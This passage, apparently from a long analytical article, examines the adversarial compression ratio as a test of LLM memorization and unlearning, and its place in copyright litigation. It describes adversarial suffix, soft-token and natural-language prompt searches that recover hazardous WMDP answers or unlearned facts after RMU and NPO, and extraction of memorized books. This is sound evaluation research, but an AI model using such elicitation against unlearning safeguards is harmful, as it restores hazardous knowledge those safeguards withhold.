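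This recommendation needs a qualification because MiniPrompt optimizes a separate prompt for each text, using the whole text, which gives it more opportunity to pass on the answer than a prompt built from a handful of questions. The length limit restrains this, but it counts tokens rather than bits, so a short prompt can still carry much of the answer, as the compressible quotation from after Llama 2's training cutoff showed.

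### The ratio after RMU and NPO

Feng and colleagues also used the ratio to test two standard unlearning methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to make the answers it should forget less likely. Feng and colleagues applied both methods to Zephyr-7B and searched for short suffixes that would make the model answer WMDP questions correctly.

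These are the median ratios when the model had to write out the answer. The RMU model had unlearned biology and cybersecurity, and each NPO model had unlearned only the subject in its name:

| Questions | Original | RMU | NPO, biology | NPO, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Chemistry | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 2.75 |

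RMU looks better here. It halved the median ratio for biology but did not change the median for chemistry, which no model had unlearned. If RMU had damaged the whole model, the chemistry median would presumably have fallen too. NPO is harder to interpret, because the ratio for cybersecurity fell more in the model that had unlearned only biology than in the model that had unlearned cybersecurity. The ratio can evidently fall in a subject that the method never targeted.

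The ranking also depends on the task. When the paper counts successes within a fixed limit on suffix length, RMU lowers the success rate for written answers and NPO raises it above the original model's. Both methods make little difference when the model only has to prefer the right letter among the four options, but a large difference when that letter must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. The letter tasks are a poor fit for the ratio because their target is one token and the search could use five. Five tokens can hold about 75 bits, while choosing among four options takes 2 bits.

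Even for the written answers, the ratio is a questionable measure of memorization. WMDP appeared after Zephyr-7B, so its answers are not known training texts, and many are presumably short, ordinary phrases. Medians well above 1 on the original model show that it can produce correct answers with little prompting, which is different from having memorized a passage.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, compared the same two methods on Zephyr-7B with other attacks. On direct questions about hazardous biology, NPO appeared to remove more knowledge, with 25% accuracy against 32% for RMU. Under the most successful attack, accuracy rose to 52% with NPO but only 36% with RMU, which agrees with the ranking by median ratio. Both methods also reduced accuracy on safe questions close to the forbidden topics, from 98% to 47% with RMU and 26% with NPO. Some of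 the fall in the ratio may reflect this wider loss.

There is also evidence that RMU hides knowledge that the ratio does not detect. In an experiment recounted by Feng and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues retrained an RMU model on five examples from outside the forget set. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its 64.4% before unlearning. Retraining can add information, as the TOFU experiment showed, but the model can hardly have learned the answers to several hundred questions from five examples, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights.

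### Soft prompts can elicit anything

A test that uses soft prompts has no effective limit on information. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) appended soft tokens to TOFU questions and counted how many it took to force the right answer. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models before and after training on TOFU, and after each of seven unlearning methods.

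For Llama 2, the attack needed an average of 3.07 soft tokens on the model that had never seen TOFU, 2.95 on the one trained on it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 on the unlearned ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. The measure is coarse because the search doubled the number of soft tokens after each failure, but a test that can't distinguish a model trained on the data from one that never saw it can't show whether another model forgot it. With the same attack, one soft token was enough to elicit 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

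This result doesn't carry over directly to the compression ratio. Each string had 150 characters drawn from a set of 94, so it contains about 980 bits. A real token carries about 15 bits, so specifying such a string would take at least 66 real tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that prompts of real tokens might suit audits better because they are weaker, but doubt whether a search could find one that makes the model output a whole passage. The 2024 experiments show that a search can do this for sentences and short quotations.

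The design Chen and colleagues used does carry over. They included a model that had never seen the data, and without it their figures would have looked like proof that all seven unlearning methods had failed.

### Unlearning methods in 2026

More recent methods do well on standard benchmarks but poorly against adversarial prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU, then used four methods, including RMU and NPO, to unlearn the 40 questions about two of TOFU's fictional authors. Three of the methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forget set. Another model then wrote and refined adversarial prompts in ordinary language. These attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time after unlearning, compared with 87.5% without it.

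The attacks clearly recovered some real information. One model reproduced word for word the sentence saying that an invented author had won the Prix Goncourt, which would be hard to guess. But the reported success rates are probably too high. A language model judged each response, and a manual check agreed with it in only seven of ten cases. Two of the three errors counted wrong answers as leaks. Another showcased recovery, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, could be guessed from his name. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the attacks succeed on a model never trained on the invented authors, so the baseline is unknown here too.

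Translating the questions into seven other languages revealed much less, with 2.95% of responses counting as leaks. This differs from the Harry Potter result, perhaps because the model had learned about the TOFU authors only in English.

Another recent proposal makes it harder to decide whether an auditor should test the public service or the model weights. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) assessed eleven unlearning methods on forgetting, retained ability, leakage and whether the provider can show evidence of deletion. None satisfied all four criteria. The paper proposes drafting each response with the original model and rejecting the draft if the unlearned model gives it a much lower probability than the original does. This improves the scores, but the original weights still hold the data and remain in use. The filter would apply to a search for short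 prompts through the public service, but a search on the original weights would produce the same ratios as before.

### Interpreting a change in the ratio

A high ratio after unlearning is the test's most useful result, because a weak search can't produce one by mistake. If the text's ratio is still 3, and similar unseen texts on the same unlearned model rarely exceed 1.1, that is strong evidence against the claim that the model has forgotten the text. If the unseen texts also reach 3, the ratio isn't evidence either way.

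A fall in the ratio is much weaker evidence. The model may have lost the text, or the unlearning may have made the working prompts harder for MiniPrompt to find. A tester can reduce this doubt by starting some searches from prompts that worked on the original model, trying many random starts and allowing more steps. A fall that persists is stronger evidence, but it still can't prove deletion. Small rises mean little too, since each search begins from random tokens and may find a shorter prompt by chance.

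The ratio also counts only exact reproduction. If unlearning taught a model to change one word whenever it recited a passage, no prompt would count as eliciting the passage, even though the model still produced almost all of it. A model that can no longer reproduce a sentence may also still state the same fact in other words. This matters a great deal if the goal is to remove someone's private details or instructions for a weapon, though it matters little if the goal is only to stop verbatim copying.

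## What could the ratio prove in a copyright dispute?

Schwarzschild and colleagues hope the ratio will give courts, regulators and model owners a way to measure the extent to which a model's weights contain a particular text. They want people without technical training to understand it, and they leave the threshold to the court because lawsuits always involve some subjective judgment. They also ask whether the law should judge fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, by how much a model has memorized.

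A high ratio, checked against similar unseen texts, would be good evidence that the weights hold the text. Courts disagree about whether holding the text makes the model an infringing copy. ACR does not appear to have played a part in any of the rulings described here, but legal scholars Lemley and Cooper (2026) cite the 2024 paper in a footnote to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, among works that discuss extraction as evidence of memorization.

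### The questions a court may ask

A copyright case about a language model can involve several questions:

- Did the developer copy the work into its training data?
- Do the model's weights contain a copy of the work?
- Does the product give copies to its users?
- Does fair use or another exception permit the copying?

The definition of ACR covers only text from the training data, so it assumes that the model was trained on the disputed passage. That is a problem if the developer won't disclose its data. A tester can drop the assumption and treat a high ratio as evidence that the passage was in the training data, provided that a matched comparison rules out predictability as the explanation. But this shows only that the passage appeared somewhere in the data. Famous lines, which compress best, also appear in reviews and on quotation websites, so a high ratio for a novel's best-known sentence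 doesn't show that the developer copied the novel.

ACR is of little use in US cases where the developer admits to copying works for training and argues that this was fair use, as developers often do. Federal district courts accepted that argument in 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, although the *Kadrey* court stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of market harm. Another court rejected it in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, mainly because Ross was building a competing legal research product.

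The ratio is most relevant to whether the weights contain a copy, and much less informative about what users receive. Cooper (2024), writing with the law professor James Grimmelmann, distinguishes extraction, in which a user deliberately makes the model produce a near-exact copy, from regurgitation, in which the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. MiniPrompt is an extreme form of extraction. No ordinary user would type its gibberish prompts, and it runs on the weights rather than on a public service with filters.

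A high ratio is also weak evidence that the model's output could replace the original in the market, because someone must already have a novel's text to run MiniPrompt on it.

### Rulings in Munich, London and the United States

The clearest ruling that memorization is copying comes from the Munich regional court. In November 2025, it ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for music that had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted that an exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble training data, but not the training of the model itself.

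The editors' headnotes to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describe a much simpler test than ACR, which lets a court decide whether a model memorized a work by comparing the work with the output of a simply worded prompt. Memorization counts as reproduction because the work is physically fixed in the model and people can perceive it indirectly. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the output to match them by chance, and considered it irrelevant that the model stores them only as probabilities.

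GEMA therefore didn't need optimized prompts, and they might have weakened part of its case. The court reasoned that responsibility for an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not if the prompt is simple. MiniPrompt clearly provokes the output, because it searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen text. The court's reasoning concerns the output, so it wouldn't prevent a court from using ACR as evidence about the weights.

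Förster (2026) notes that some German legal scholars support the ruling on memorization. An appeal was pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote in mid-2026. In July 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno (LG München I, 2026). It again found copying in the model, which it compared to a JPEG or MP3 file, as reported in The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

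The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper point out that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence, so the two courts didn't necessarily disagree about the same facts. ACR counts text tokens, so it would have to be redefined before it could be used on Getty's photographs.

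US courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights contain a copy of a memorized work. They have rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because its developer trained it on copyrighted material.

### How easy does extraction have to be?

Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Their argument starts from the US Copyright Act, which requires a copy to be stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce the work from it, with a machine if necessary. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, though he had no clients in the area as of July 2026.

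Lemley and Cooper compare a model with Microsoft Word. Word can produce any of the Harry Potter books, but only if somebody types in the whole book, so nobody would say that Word contains it. A file system can produce a stored book from just its file name. For Lemley and Cooper, a key difference is how much information the user has to put in to get the work out.

ACR measures something close to this. The 4-token prompt that produces a 12-token line from *Hamlet* is a bit like a file name, while the 45-token prompt for a 26-token biographical sentence is more like typing the sentence into Word. This analogy is arguably a better legal rationale for the ratio than the one in the paper, because it explains why a court should care about prompt length.

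A short prompt may take a lot of work to find. MiniPrompt needs the model's weights, the complete text and sometimes hours of computation. Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court would find a copy if extracting the work takes thousands of attempts, and a single MiniPrompt search can test far more prompts than that. But once found, the prompt works every time, at least on the same hardware and software. A court would have to decide whether to count the effort of finding the prompt or only the effort of using it.

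Suppressed text raises a similar problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a system prompt that hides memorized quotations a way to evade the law, but a court might treat effective suppression as a defense. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy users can't practically reach could be *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to infringe, though they acknowledge that no court has applied the doctrine this way. ACR can refute a developer's claim that the text is gone, but not a claim that users can't reach it.

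This defense is weaker for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters, and if the weights contain a copy of a copyrighted text, each download makes another copy of it.

### Memorization on the scale of a book

ACR's published targets are sentences and short quotations, while many lawsuits concern whole books. Experiments by Lemley, Cooper and colleagues come much closer to what a court would want to know. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, 99.2% similar to the original on simple measures of text overlap. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced new prose in a similar style and no near-verbatim copying.

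ACR would be a poor test of the Harry Potter result if the tester used the whole book as the target. Most of the differences from the book were in formatting or British versus American spelling, but under the exact-match rule a single "mom" in place of "mum" is a failure. US courts instead ask whether two works are substantially similar, and small changes don't prevent infringement.

A tester could instead divide the book into passages. Its roughly 100,000 tokens would make 2,000 passages of 50 tokens each. If every search took ten hours, the worst case in the 2024 paper, one graphics card would need more than two years to test them all. The ten-hour figure comes from models much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, and the two-year total doesn't include a matched control book. By comparison, Lemley and Cooper report that completion-based tests of about 0.1% of Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000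 pirated ebooks, took more than a year of GPU time. Testing a random sample of passages with ACR would be more realistic.

The ratio is a better fit for song lyrics and poems, since a whole work may be only a few hundred tokens long. It also gives a result for each text, whereas the usual measure is an average extraction rate over a dataset. Cooper argues in *What Copyright Can Learn From Memorization Measurements of Language Models* that such averages don't suit litigation about specific works.

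### Memorized text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book a model can memorize without being able to reproduce it in practice. They took books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data and paired each with a book the same author published after the training cutoff. They slid a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

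The threshold was the highest probability of any passage in the newer book, excluding passages that quoted older texts. Any passage in the older book with a higher probability counted as memorized. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was 10⁻²¹, and 68.5% of the book was in passages above it. The share was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, showed effectively no memorization.

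These thresholds are far too low for anyone to see the text in practice. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p = 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of extracting the passage. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore also asked how much of the book a user could extract with 100,000 attempts per passage. For the same 95% chance, p must be at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met that threshold. Allowing up to five token edits per passage raised the figure to 18.7%.

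The model holds copies of more than two-thirds of the novel if everything memorized counts as a copy, but only about an eighth if users must be able to feasibly extract the text. Even an eighth is a generous estimate, because Lemley and Cooper doubt that users would make 1,000 attempts. It is still far more than US law requires for infringement, so the choice of definition might not change the outcome for this book. It would decide the outcome for a book whose memorized passages all had probabilities of, say, 10⁻¹⁵.

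ACR can't show whether a model would reproduce a passage when given ordinary prompts. An optimized prompt might, in principle, make greedy decoding produce a passage that the model would almost never generate from the preceding page. Optimized prompts are useful for finding hidden memorization, but a court concerned with practical access would also need to know what ordinary prompts produce.

### The case for separating memorization from copyright

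Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement, so courts shouldn't treat it as copying. An image generator can infringe by drawing a recognizable Super Mario in a pose that appears in none of its training images. A model may also memorize facts, stock phrases or other material that copyright doesn't protect. Both objections apply to ACR, because it doesn't measure the copying of characters and plots, and its best-known success is a line by Shakespeare, whose works are in the public domain.

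Haviv and colleagues also argue that a successful extraction doesn't show that the model holds a copy. A PDF counts as a copy because standard software can open it. An encrypted PDF contains the same information, but if nobody has the key, it arguably isn't a copy. They say extraction attacks are more like reconstructing a deleted file with special tools and prior knowledge. They also compare extraction to reconstructing images from brain scans, which doesn't show that the brain contains a copy of the image.

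Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan comparison fails because a separate system draws the picture, whereas a language model generates the text itself. In their view, the prompt affects whether anyone can observe the memorized text, not whether training stored it in the model. They add that a properly validated test rules out the prompt as the source of the text.

That last condition matters a great deal for ACR because MiniPrompt builds its prompt using every word of the target, so it relies on more prior knowledge than a completion test does. The reply needs a matched comparison to answer the objection. Even then, it seems right about the technical question of what the weights contain but leaves open whether that should matter legally. Lemley and Cooper themselves would prefer a rule based on infringing output, but they doubt that US law already works that way.

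In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag accepts that "compression" is technically accurate for AI training but considers it thoroughly misleading for anyone who thinks of MP3s and ZIP files. An MP3 encoder applies the same rules to every song and keeps a recognizable version of each, whereas a language model memorizes unevenly, and nobody can reliably predict which works it will retain. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* used the analogy at a hearing in May 2025 to argue that training merely squeezes expressive works into a smaller form, and the Munich court's comparison in the Suno case is similar.

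The name "compression ratio" can lead to the same mistake. A ratio of 3 for one sentence is evidence about that sentence and doesn't show that the model is a compressed archive of the whole book. Used carefully, ACR can provide some of the evidence Sag wants about how much a model memorized, since it tests texts one at a time. But it doesn't show whether the memorization appears in production, which Sag thinks is what matters for fair use.

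### Disputed measurements as evidence

A dispute over another memorization measure suggests how an opposing expert might attack ACR. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu et al., 2026) reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that current and prospective plaintiffs want to cite the paper, but argues that its headline figures are invalid.

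Liu and colleagues prompted each model with detailed summaries of a book's passages, collected 100 responses to each summary, and counted every match of at least five words. Cooper objects that five-word matches can be coincidences, that the summaries may supply the matching words, and that nobody ran the procedure on books published after the models' training. The fragments would also be a poor substitute for the book, because a reader would need the original to put them in order. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which are hundreds of words long, are genuine.

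Most of these objections apply to ACR as its inventors used it, because of the leakage and missing controls described earlier. Its targets are also short. The lines from *Hamlet* and Wayne Gretzky are far shorter than 50 tokens (about 37 words), which Cooper gives as the field's usual minimum for a convincing match.

Choosing longer passages would help less under ACR than in a completion test, where the prompt comes from the text before the passage. Under ACR, a 50-token passage counts as memorized if a 49-token prompt produces it, and a prompt that long could contain most of the passage's distinctive words.
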